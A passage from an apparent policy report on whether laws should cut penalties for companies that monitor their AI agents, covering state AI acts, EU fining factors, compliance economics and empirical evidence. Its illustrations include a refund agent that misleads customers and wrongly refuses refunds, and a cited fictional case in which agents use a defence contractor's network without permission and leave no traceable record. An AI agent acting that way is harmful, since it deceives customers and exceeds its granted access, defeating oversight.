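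This defence does not require the company to correct what it finds. A separate provision requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and bars the suit if the company cures the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent another. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that cannot be cured, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

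Read literally, the defence is generous enough to cover a company that learned of a violation from a customer's complaint and then did nothing, because the company would have discovered the violation through feedback. A court might well be reluctant to excuse that company, but it would find no clear reason in the text to refuse.

A company also rarely needs the defence when an agent misbehaves unprompted, because most of the act's prohibitions on private companies require intent. A company must not, for example, deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage crime or self-harm. If an agent started rejecting older job applicants and nobody had intended it, the deployer would not have violated the act. A company that did intend to discriminate would rarely need a test to find that out, so the defence seems useful mainly when one part of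 a company discovers what another part has been doing. No court appears to have applied the defence yet.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required deployers to use reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could demonstrate it with a risk management program consistent with NIST's AI framework. The act also gave an affirmative defence to companies that found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. Texas used similar wording but demanded less, since it didn't require a cure and made the framework a condition of only one route to the defence.

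Colorado has since abandoned this approach. The governor signed a replacement act on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care. It would cover an agent that screened the retailer's job applicants but not one that handled toaster refunds. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology, explain adverse outcomes within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

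The new act has no defence based on a compliance program. Byte Back (2026) reports that the legislature replaced the affirmative defence with a 60-day period to cure violations. The attorney general must offer this period whenever a cure seems possible, except to companies that violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. The cure provision expires in 2030. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the affirmative defences matters less than it appears. That is plausible, since the legislature also removed the duty of care, so companies have less to defend themselves against.

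A right to cure does not reward a compliance program. A company that tested its hiring agent every week gets the same 60 days to fix a violation as one that never tested it. The right may even favour the company that never tested, because a company that knew about a violation can lose the cure period, and one that never tests is less likely to know. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report every year how many companies received a cure period and how many failed to use it.

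Connecticut addressed hiring more directly. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) bars employers from defending themselves against a discrimination complaint by saying they used automated technology. But the court or the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the tests, their results and the employer's response. The act guarantees no particular benefit for good tests, but the criteria are sensible. An employer that last tested its system three years ago, or found a bias and ignored it, would have only weak evidence to offer.

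The act also creates a pilot scheme for independent organisations that verify AI models. Companies can use these organisations' findings in some private lawsuits but not against state enforcement. According to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have given companies some protection from the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws if they followed an approved safe harbour program. In the enacted act, the section that had contained this proposal covers state agencies' own AI systems instead.

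Virginia has only commissioned a study, under an act that gives companies no defence. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required a report by 1 November 2026 on whether to develop a framework for independent verifiers.

### How European regulators set fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act instead give regulators a list of factors to weigh when they decide whether to fine a company and how much. The table compares Article 83(2) of the GDPR with Article 99(7) of the AI Act.

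| Factor | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, gravity and duration of the violation, including the people affected and the damage | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it was intentional or negligent | Yes | Yes |
| What the company did to reduce the harm | Yes | Yes |
| The company's responsibility, given its technical and organisational measures | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Yes | Yes |
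| How the authorities found out, including whether the company told them | Yes | Yes |
| Other aggravating or mitigating factors, such as profit from the violation | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier violations and compliance with earlier orders | Yes | No |
| Types of personal data involved | Yes | No |
| Adherence to an approved code of conduct or certification scheme | Yes | No |
| Fines from other authorities for the same violation or activity | No | Yes |
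| The company's size, turnover and market share | No | Yes |

Under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, a compliance program counts mainly as one of a company's "technical and organisational measures" and rarely reduces a fine by much. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in its 2023 guidelines on fines that these measures will usually be a neutral or aggravating factor. The law already requires them, so a company deserves a reduction only in exceptional cases where it went beyond its obligations. The US sentencing guidelines take nearly the opposite view and subtract three points from a company's culpability score simply for having an effective program.

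A company's actions after a violation can help it more. When the ICO fined British Airways in 2020 for a data breach, it started from £30 million and took off 20% for mitigating factors, including the airline's prompt notification and cooperation. It took off a further £4 million because of the pandemic.

The AI Act's penalty rules have applied since August 2025, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most of the duties the Act places on deployers. Many of those duties do not yet apply. According to *Agent Compliance*, by the news site Forkast, the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment, which include record-keeping duties, until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products until 2 August 2028. It will therefore be some time before anyone can tell how much regulators reduce fines for deployers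 that monitored their agents well.

### A named standard or an open test

A named standard lets a company find out in advance what it must do. A firm that wants Ohio's protection can choose a listed framework, compare its controls with it and fill the gaps before anything goes wrong. A manager deciding whether to pay for a program can also point to a definite benefit. Skansen's managers had no comparable way of knowing whether their controls were adequate.

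But a company that is rewarded for following a list has a reason to do only what is on the list. NIST's profile for generative AI contains more than 200 suggested actions, and none is to check whether a shop's agent describes its returns policy correctly. The retailer could document its work on most of them without reading any of the agent's refusals. The profile is also a less predictable legal test than it looks, because NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance from which companies could choose what suited them. It is therefore unclear how many of the actions amount to substantial compliance.

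Standards for agents may also go out of date quickly. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, the length of tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would increase eightfold during the year that Ohio gives companies to adopt a revised framework. Trout and colleagues still want governments to recognise effective private standards in regulatory guidance or procurement, and they call for new, prescriptive standards written for agents. If kept up to date, those would suit a deployer better than a general framework from 2024.

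An open test of reasonableness avoids these problems because a court can fit it to the case. The court can consider what this retailer should have done about its refund agent, given the retailer's size, the number of customers affected and the complaints it received. The drawback is uncertainty, because a company learns whether its program was good enough only after something has gone wrong, from people who know that the program failed to stop it.

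AI agents could make the open test harder to apply. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the company took against them. An AI agent chooses how to reach a goal, so its actions can be unexpected, and the paper suggests that rules based on human foresight may become increasingly unworkable.

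This objection seems too strong for cases like the retailer's. It was easy to foresee that an agent handling refunds might misstate a customer's right to a refund, even though nobody could have predicted which customer it would mislead or in what words. The CMA uses much the same failure as an example in its guidance. A court could reasonably expect the retailer to check for such errors regularly, even if no precaution could have ruled them out. The objection is stronger for an agent with a broad goal and access to many other systems, because its deployer may not be able to list the main ways it could break the law.

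The health-data amendment combines the two approaches by naming the sources of acceptable practices and requiring proof that the company used those practices for a year. A law could also presume that a deployer took reasonable care if it followed a recognised standard for agents. Texas already presumes reasonable care, but for every defendant, including those with no program, so the presumption doesn't reward companies for having one. If the presumption depended on following a standard, the retailer would know beforehand what to build, and the regulator could still defeat it by showing, for instance, that complaints about false refusals had gone unread for a month.

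## When a penalty reduction makes self-policing worthwhile

A compliance program prevents some violations and exposes others. If the retailer has someone read its refund agent's refusals every week, the agent will probably mislead fewer customers, but the retailer will also have a written record of the times it misled them. Prosecutors and customers' lawyers can demand that record. Unless the penalty reduction makes up for this added legal risk, the retailer may save money by not reviewing the refusals.

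### Why looking can cost a company money

Two US law professors, Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, developed the economic version of this argument. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) argued that strict liability can discourage a company from policing its own staff. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) then compared the liability rules that might solve the problem.

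Monitoring affects a company's expected penalties in two ways. Employees who expect to be caught commit fewer violations, which lowers the penalties. But the authorities also learn of more of the violations that still occur, which raises them.

In their example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each violation, so the company pays one penalty on average. Monitoring reduces the violations to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two, so the company pays an average of one and a half penalties, plus the cost of monitoring. The company therefore does better by not monitoring, even though monitoring would prevent two violations. Raising the penalty does not help, because the company would still pay more penalties on average if it monitored.

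The example realistically assumes that the authorities can obtain what the company finds. US prosecutors can subpoena a company's records, and a company has no right against self-incrimination. Arlen and Kraakman mention the trading firm Princeton Newport, whose own documents and taped telephone calls gave the government evidence of alleged wrongdoing.

The problem does not affect some compliance measures, which make violations harder or less rewarding without making detection more likely. For example, if the retailer allows its agent to describe customers' rights only in approved wording, it reduces violations without creating new evidence. Ordinary liability already rewards that. Reading the agent's past refusals, however, uncovers violations that might have stayed hidden. A regulator that can offer only limited leniency should therefore use it to reward detection and reporting.

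### How large the credit must be

A simple formula gives the size of the credit a company needs. Let c be the yearly cost of the program and F the full penalty. The chance of a violation in a given year is q0 without the program and q1 with it, and the chance that the authorities detect and punish a violation is p0 without the program and p1 with it. The credit, r, is the share of the penalty that the company avoids. The program saves the company money if:

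c + q1·p1·(1−r)·F < q0·p0·F

The left side is the company's expected yearly cost with a program, and the right side is its expected yearly cost without one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the retailer faces a $50 million penalty and a program would cost $0.5 million a year. The program would reduce the yearly chance of a violation from 20% to 12% but raise the chance of detection from 20% to 60%.

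| Retailer's position | Calculation ($ million) | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 0.20 × 0.20 × 50 | $2.0 million |
| Program, no credit | 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.60 × 50 | $4.1 million |
| Program, 37.5% credit | 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.60 × 31.25 | $2.75 million |
| Program, 60% credit | 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.60 × 20 | $1.94 million |

Self-policing is worthwhile only if the penalty reduction exceeds about 58%. Under the US sentencing formula, a company with a culpability score of 5 would get a 60% reduction, which is just enough, but a company with a score of 8 would get only 37.5%.

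Without credit, the retailer would lose $2.1 million a year by adopting the program, but the program may still benefit society. Each year it costs $0.5 million and prevents an average of 0.08 violations, so it is worth having if a typical violation does more than $6.25 million of harm.

A larger penalty reduces the credit the retailer needs, but only slightly. If the penalty rose tenfold to $500 million, the credit would still have to exceed 46%, and no penalty, however large, would bring that figure below 44%. A 37.5% credit would therefore never be enough. The retailer would need no credit if its program prevented far more violations. If the program reduced the yearly chance of a violation to 4%, for example, the retailer's expected cost would be $1.7 million even at the full penalty.

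### What the formula leaves out

Credit does not reduce what the retailer owes customers who sue, or the business it loses when a violation becomes public, and a program makes both losses more likely. In the example, the 60% credit saves the retailer only $60,000 a year, so an extra loss of about $1.9 million per detected violation would cancel that saving. If the extra loss were $10 million, the credit would have to exceed 67% for the program to be worthwhile.

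The retailer must also be confident of receiving the credit, because the reward is worth less if a judge might find its program ineffective. The retailer would have to be about 97% sure of getting the 60% cut for the program to be worth its cost. Arlen and Kraakman share this concern. They prefer separate rewards for monitoring and reporting when a company might fail one of its duties through no fault of its own, because under an all-or-nothing rule it might give up on both.

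The formula also treats the company as a single, profit-maximising decision-maker. In practice, managers make the decision, and in a large listed company they bear much of the burden of a program but do not pay the company's fines. The retailer's managers would have to find $0.5 million in this year's budget to save an average of $60,000 a year. The program would also make each penalty smaller but raise the yearly chance of receiving one from 4% to 7.2%, so a head of customer service who expected to be fired after any penalty would be safer without it.

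Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to add incentives for individuals, such as liability for supervisors or rewards for employees who report violations. Buell, a law professor at Duke University, says that incentives are harder to target well at managers who did not commit the violation themselves. When AI agents are involved, managers often will not have committed the violation.

The retailer could also announce a program and not run it, which would be cheaper if employees believed the announcement. The chance of a violation might then fall to 12% while the chance of detection stayed at 20%, for an expected cost of $1.2 million, compared with $1.94 million for a real program with a 60% credit. Arlen and Kraakman expect employees to realise that the company has no reason to follow through, and to stop believing the announcement. For a real program to be cheaper than the announcement alone, the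 credit would have to exceed 81%, and courts would have to be able to tell a real program from a sham one.

### Whether credit weakens deterrence

One objection to generous credit, which these calculations all seem to favour, is that it makes breaking the law cheaper. Under a complete defence, the retailer would spend $0.5 million a year on its program and pay no penalty for the violations that still occurred. It would have less reason to take further precautions, or to consider whether an AI agent should handle refunds at all. Arlen opposes a complete defence for companies with good programs but supports deferred and non-prosecution agreements, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

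Arlen and Kraakman propose raising the penalty for companies that do not police themselves and reducing it for those that do. Even a company with an excellent program should pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. It then pays for the full harm on average, because the penalties for detected violations make up for the violations that authorities miss.

Suppose each of the retailer's violations does $15 million of harm. With a program, the authorities detect 60% of violations, so the reduced penalty should be $25 million. That is a 50% credit against the original $50 million penalty, which is too small to make the program worthwhile. But if the full penalty rose to $75 million, the retailer would expect to pay $3.0 million a year without a program and $2.3 million with one. It would adopt the program and still have a reason to prevent further violations.

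This seems right in principle but is often difficult in practice. Some companies cannot pay a higher penalty. Arlen and Kraakman cite research by Mark Cohen, who found that 35.7% of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford even to compensate for the harm they had done. The law may also limit the penalty, as it does when the CMA fines a company for breaching UK consumer law. A regulator that cannot raise the penalty further must choose between a credit that is too small to encourage monitoring and a reduced penalty that is too small to cover the harm.

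The courts would also need to estimate how likely the authorities were to detect a violation, which is hard when nobody knows how many went undetected. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge this difficulty but argue that the full penalty can be approximate as long as it is high enough and the courts can recognise inadequate monitoring.

### Whether the US credit is large enough

Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the US sentencing credit is too small and too easily lost. Companies whose managers took part in the crime gain the least from a compliance program because their culpability scores are higher, and at a score of 13 or 14 the credit has no effect on the fine. Arlen expects many companies to be in this position, because crimes such as securities fraud and health care fraud usually involve someone with authority. She estimates that companies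 with more than 200 employees will typically start with a score of at least 8.

One of her examples shows how little a moderate credit can achieve. A company with 1,000 employees expects seven crimes, each with a one-in-ten chance of detection. A program would prevent three of the crimes but raise the chance of detecting each of the other four to one in four. With a credit of 33%, the company's expected fines would fall only from 70% to 67% of a single full fine. A program that cost more than 3% of that fine would leave the company worse off.

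A company can lose even this credit if it fails to report an offence promptly. A company that discovers a violation has to compare the reduced penalty, which is almost certain if it reports, with the chance of paying the full one if it doesn't. Arlen calculates that if the authorities have only a 20% chance of catching the company without its help, the reduced penalty must be less than a fifth of the full one to make reporting worthwhile, so a 60% cut is far too small.

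Defenders of the guidelines can reply that the guidelines also influence companies that are never sentenced. Murphy (2002), in *The Federal Sentencing Guidelines for Organizations*, noted that courts sentenced only 304 organisations in fiscal year 2000, but that the guidelines had created a new occupation of advising companies on compliance. Murphy chaired the Sentencing Commission at the time and was defending its work. Her evidence shows that companies were spending money on compliance programs, but the programs may not have detected much.

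The better reply is that prosecutors offer much larger rewards than judges do. Arlen accepts this, writing that the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting cooperative companies gives them a stronger incentive than the guidelines do. Of the 60% of violations that come to light with a program, suppose the retailer finds and reports two thirds first and receives a declination with no penalty. For the other third, it receives only the 37.5% credit. Its expected cost then falls to $1.25 million a year, compared with $2.0 million without a program.

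This is persuasive for ordinary corporate crime, if companies trust prosecutors to decline to charge them, but much less so for the refund agent. If no human at the retailer knew about the false statements, there may be no crime to charge. The retailer would then mainly face consumer law, and if it expects no credit there, a program more than doubles its expected cost, as the second row of the table shows.

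### Logs and repeated violations

AI agents make this problem worse in one respect, because a company's logs of their actions can be strong evidence against the company. If detailed logs raised the chance of detection with a program from 60% to 90%, the retailer would need a penalty cut of more than 72%. The 60% cut would no longer be enough, and the retailer would have a financial reason to keep poor logs.

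Without logs, it may be hard to show whose agent did what. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional case in which a homeowner asks an AI system to improve a slow internet connection. Several agents work on the task, and one or more of them use a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI investigates three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can identify the one that approved the plan. The paper argues that the law must be able to connect every action by an AI system to a responsible human. A deployer that expects no credit for its records may prefer that its agents' actions stay hard to trace.

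One solution is to make every deployer keep logs, whether or not it has a compliance program, so that the retailer could no longer reduce its exposure by keeping no records. Suppose the chance of detection were then 60% without a program and 90% with one. Even with no credit, the retailer would expect to pay $6.0 million a year without a program and $5.9 million with one. Mandatory logging could therefore replace much of the credit.

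Another solution is to prevent the authorities from using what a company finds. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had given some form of legal privilege to companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman criticise these laws because the privilege deprives the government of evidence against the individuals responsible. A similar privilege for AI agents' logs would also keep evidence from customers whom the agents misled.

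Agents can also make the penalty much larger, because one faulty instruction can produce thousands of violations. A penalty based on the number of violations, the company's gain, or the customers' losses keeps growing until someone stops the agent.

That gives the retailer a reason to monitor even without credit. The formula uses the same penalty with and without a program, but a program that catches the error early also keeps the penalty down. If weekly reviews kept the penalty below about $20.8 million, rather than the $50 million it would reach without them, the program would pay for itself without credit. The retailer gets this benefit only if someone reads the logs and corrects the agent. Storing the logs unread makes the retailer easier to catch while the penalty keeps growing.

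## Whether credit and compliance programs have improved conduct

Compliance credit improves conduct only if the prospect of a lower penalty persuades companies to adopt compliance programs and those programs then reduce violations. Either step can fail while the other succeeds. Retailers might all buy software to monitor their AI agents but never read its warnings, so the credit would change what they buy without reducing violations. Or careful retailers might monitor their agents well for other reasons, so their programs would reduce violations but the credit would add nothing.

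There are three questions: whether credit leads companies to adopt programs, whether programs reduce violations, and whether credit reduces violations by leading companies to adopt programs. People often cite an answer to one as if it settled the others. The main studies concern human wrongdoing in fields such as pollution, workplace safety and competition law, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy.

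### The EPA's Audit Policy

Some of the best evidence comes from the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which dates from 1995. The EPA's civil penalties have two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the law, such as the cost of a filter it never installed. The other, the gravity-based part, punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. According to EPA (2021), the agency waives the whole gravity-based part if a company meets nine conditions. In the version of the policy that the EPA adopted in 2000, these are:

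1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. It did so before a regulator or an outside party would probably have found the violation anyway.
5. It corrected the violation, usually within 60 days.
6. It took steps to prevent a repetition.
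7. It had not committed a similar violation in the past few years.
8. The violation did not cause serious harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or breach an existing order or agreement.
9. The company cooperated.

A company that meets every condition except the first still gets a 75% reduction. The EPA does not recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify, and does not routinely ask for their audit reports. But it can still collect whatever a company gained by breaking the law, according to EPA's *Compliance Incentives*.

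These terms are closer to a Justice Department declination than to the sentencing credit, because they require the company to report itself. Under a similar policy for consumer law, the retailer would qualify if its weekly review caught the refund agent's false statements and the retailer promptly told the regulator, corrected the agent and repaid the money.

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Some had failed to install required pollution controls, but many disclosures concerned paperwork, such as a missing report on toxic emissions. Companies tend to disclose less serious violations than inspectors find, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of how much pollution the policy has prevented.

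### Whether credit leads companies to adopt programs

Companies adopt compliance programs when they fear punishment. *Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026) describes almost uniform adoption in areas where enforcement has been significant, including bribery, money laundering, antitrust, privacy and cybersecurity. The U.S. Sentencing Commission gives its own guidelines much of the credit for companies' efforts to police themselves.

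It is hard to tell how much of this was due to leniency, because leniency and punishment are usually combined. A company that fears a large fine has a reason to prevent violations even if a compliance program would not reduce the fine. Few companies can have counted on the sentencing credit itself, since federal courts gave it to only 11 organisations in thirty years. However, prosecutors consider the same programs when they decide whether to bring charges.

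The Audit Policy allows a better test, because some plants had more reason to use it than others. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that plants were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Plants with immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported were also more likely to disclose. The immunity finding is fairly direct evidence that leniency changes what companies do. The enforcement finding is less certain, since other research on the policy detected no such effect.

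However, a company can disclose a violation without having a compliance program. For example, a plant manager who happens to notice a missing report can disclose it and never conduct another audit.

Evidence about programs themselves comes from Australia, where the competition and consumer regulator has encouraged companies to adopt them since 1991 and has sometimes forced them to. In *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses by mail between mid-2004 and mid-2005, asking which parts of a compliance system they had in place. Most had only some of the parts, and many seemed half-hearted about them, but businesses that had faced enforcement action had done more. *The Fels Effect*, also by Parker and Nielsen, points out that the survey was anonymous and confidential, so managers had less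 reason to exaggerate.

Like the American research, this suggests that enforcement prompts companies to start compliance programs. Leniency seems to make companies more willing to report the misconduct they find, but there is much less evidence that it leads them to start looking for it.

### Why violations are hard to count

It is harder to find out whether programs reduce violations, because researchers can normally count only detected violations, and a good program raises the share that is detected.

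Suppose three retailers use similar refund agents, and each agent refuses 20,000 refunds a year. The first retailer has no compliance program. The second has a paper program, with a policy on responsible AI, but nobody reads the refusals. In both cases the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 customers, and complaints reveal 5% of these errors. The third retailer has an employee read some of the refusals every week and correct the agent's instructions. This halves the number of wrongful refusals to 500 and raises the share detected to 30%.

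| Retailer | Wrongful refusals | Share detected | Violations on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Paper program | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Real program | 500 | 30% | 150 |

The third retailer has half as many violations as each of the others but three times as many on record. On average, the two retailers with programs have 25% fewer wrongful refusals than the one without, but 100 recorded violations against its 50. A researcher who saw only the recorded violations might conclude that programs double the number of violations. The same distortion arises whenever a program raises the share of violations detected by a larger factor than it reduces the violations themselves.

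One solution is to have an outsider examine every company equally closely. An auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen refusals from each retailer would find about 50 wrongful ones at the first, 50 at the second and 25 at the third. Researchers can seldom do this with employees, who leave no complete record of what they say to customers, but they often could with AI agents if deployers kept logs and let outsiders read them.

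Even with a perfect count, comparing companies that have programs with those that don't could mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. A retailer with conscientious managers is more likely to review its agent, but it would probably have had fewer violations anyway, which makes programs look better than they are. Other companies adopt programs because they have just been in trouble, which makes programs look worse. Comparing a company's record before and after adoption can also mislead, because one that adopts a program after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year even if the program does nothing.

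Researchers do not agree on what to measure. *The Challenge of Empirical Research on Business Compliance in Regulatory Capitalism* (Parker and Nielsen, 2009) describes how difficult it is to define and measure compliance. Some studies use official records of violations, and others use managers' answers to questionnaires or a physical result such as pollution. A program could easily do well on one measure and badly on another.

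### Whether programs reduce violations

The strongest evidence that programs can work comes from Toffel and Short's second study of the Audit Policy, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). It found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in detail. The researchers studied plants covered by the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. They matched each plant that had disclosed a violation with plants in the same industry that had not, but that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The sample had 19,986 plants, of which 688 had disclosed. The researchers then compared how the two groups changed from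 two years before the disclosure to five years after.

The study measured environmental performance by accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, which many plants must report every year. After disclosing, plants had 20% fewer of these releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year for plants that had previously averaged 1.7. The odds of having any such release in a given year fell by 43%.

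Accidental releases were a sensible measure because they do not depend on inspectors in the way that recorded violations do. Regulators inspected the plants 17% less often after they disclosed, so inspectors would probably have found fewer violations even if nothing had improved. Plants still have to notice and report releases, but a plant that audits itself should notice more of them, in which case the true improvement was larger than 20%.

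The results varied with plants' compliance records. Plants with no recorded violations or enforcement actions in the year they disclosed or the two years before had 23% fewer releases. Plants with worse records had only 7% fewer, a drop that could easily have been due to chance. Toffel and Short conclude that self-policing helps good companies do better but does little for bad ones. That is plausible but not certain, since the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

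Matching the plants makes the comparison much fairer, but it cannot rule out every other explanation. A new manager who took safety seriously might have disclosed old violations and repaired the tanks in the same year. The disclosure would then be a sign of the improvement, not its cause. Toffel and Short are mainly interested in disclosure as such a sign. They argue that a company's claim to police itself is informative only if a bad company would have a lot to lose by making it. A bad company loses almost nothing by adopting a code of conduct, whereas admitting a violation invites the regulator to look more closely.

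This may explain why most earlier research, as Toffel and Short summarise it, found little connection between self-regulation and better compliance or performance. Many of the schemes studied were easy to join and did not check their members. The distinction also matters for AI agents. Any retailer can buy monitoring software and publish a policy, but one that reports 150 wrongful refusals has given the regulator information that a program existing only on paper would not produce.

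Auditing has not always improved compliance, even in environmental law. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford (2011) studied hazardous waste producers in Michigan and found that auditing had no significant effect on their long-term compliance.

*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) examined the kind of ethics program that the US sentencing guidelines encourage. It compared large US companies' ethics codes, communication, training and personnel practices with their violations of federal workplace safety rules. Companies with more extensive programs did not have fewer violations, and the researchers suspected that some used their programs to deflect blame. Falling profits were associated with more violations.

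This is a weak test of compliance programs in general. Recorded safety violations depend partly on how often inspectors visit and how many problems workers report, and a company may have expanded its program because of earlier violations. The programs also covered general ethics, not safety. A course on conflicts of interest won't make anyone put a guard on a machine, just as a retailer's anti-bribery training would not stop its AI refund agent from misleading customers. But the result still counts against giving a company credit merely for having a code and a training course. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance*, also found little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct.

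The Australian survey is more encouraging but addresses a narrower question. In *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), Parker and Nielsen used the 999 responses to show that formal systems were associated, to some extent, with better day-to-day management of compliance, though managers' values and the resources available to them also mattered. They measured management practices, not violations, so a business could score well and still break the law. The answers about systems and about management practices also came from the same questionnaire, so a manager who overrated the system probably overrated how well it worked.

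### Whether credit reduces violations

None of these studies settles whether offering credit reduces violations. Every plant in Toffel and Short's sample could use the Audit Policy, whether or not it did, so the comparison does not show how the plants would have behaved if the EPA had offered no leniency. The offer could even do harm. A company might disclose small accidental violations to win the regulator's trust, expect fewer inspections in return, and take less care to prevent avoidable violations.

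The best evidence comes from cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices. In 1993 the Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first member of a cartel to report it, if no investigation was under way. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Nathan Miller, 2009) examined twenty years of US cases to see what difference this made.

The detection problem is acute for cartels, because undiscovered ones do not appear in the data. Miller therefore looked at the timing of discoveries. If leniency helps the authorities detect cartels, discoveries should rise soon after the policy begins. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. The data followed this pattern, and Miller estimated that leniency had raised the rate of detection by 62% and cut the rate of cartel formation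 by 59%.

The exact percentages may be wrong because they depend on Miller's model of how cartels behave, but the rise and later fall in discoveries are hard to explain if leniency had no effect. However, leniency may work unusually well against cartels, because each member has a strong reason to report before another does and leaves it to face the penalty. The retailer has no partner that could report its agent's false statements first. Employees offered a financial reward for reporting might put it under similar pressure, but only if they know what the agent is doing.

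Miller's study also examined a reward for disclosure. Until 2019, the Justice Department's antitrust prosecutors generally gave companies no credit for a compliance program when deciding whether to bring charges. The study is therefore evidence for rewarding companies that report violations, but not for rewarding those that have a compliance program.

### Why inspection still matters

If credit works partly by making companies fear discovery, it should work better where regulators keep looking for violations themselves. Short and Toffel's 2010 article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 to test whether US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promises without an explicit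 threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep them.

Close surveillance helped, but explicit threats did not. One explanation is that a plant that promises to audit itself to escape a particular punishment has little reason to continue once the threat has passed, while regular inspections give it a reason every year.

This is a problem for regulators who reward self-policing with fewer inspections. Toffel and Short found that plants with good records received 23% fewer inspections after disclosing, although the EPA had not promised this. Their releases still fell, so a moderate reduction seems safe for companies like these, and it frees inspectors to visit others. But ending inspections of such companies altogether would remove one of the conditions that seem to make their promises reliable.

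Inspections also reduce harm directly. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied California workplaces that the state's safety regulator had randomly chosen to inspect. Injuries fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Because the selection was random, differences between good and bad employers cannot easily explain the result. No study of compliance credit has quite the same advantage, since companies choose whether to seek credit.

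The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis that combines 80 statistical results from 58 studies of what deters corporate crime. It divides deterrents into laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Of the three single measures, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and its effect was not consistent across all types of study. Combinations had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The researchers suggest that regular inspections, together with cooperation or education aimed at the industry, may substantially reduce offending.

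The meta-analysis covers what governments do to companies, so it does not test whether compliance programs or credit for them work. It is also getting old. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version by the same researchers, used a literature search from the summer of 2012, and in 2020 three of them published a plan for an update, *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a commentary on the 2016 article, calls its conclusions credible given how little systematic data exists, and describes more frequent inspections as particularly important.

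Together, the studies support offering credit in addition to inspections but not instead of them. The case is strongest for companies that have good records, report their own violations and still expect the regulator to visit, and weakest for those that can show only a code, a training course and a compliance department. If the CMA offered the retailer a lower fine for monitoring its refund agent, it would do well to require the retailer to report the errors it found, and to periodically read a random sample of the agent's refusals itself. Otherwise the CMA could easily conclude, wrongly, that the retailer with 50 recorded violations behaves better than the retailer with 150.

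## How compliance programs come to exist only on paper

A regulator that cannot rely on the number of recorded violations to judge a compliance program usually looks at what is easy to see, such as a written policy, a training course, a hotline or a named person in charge. A company can have all of these without changing how it does business.

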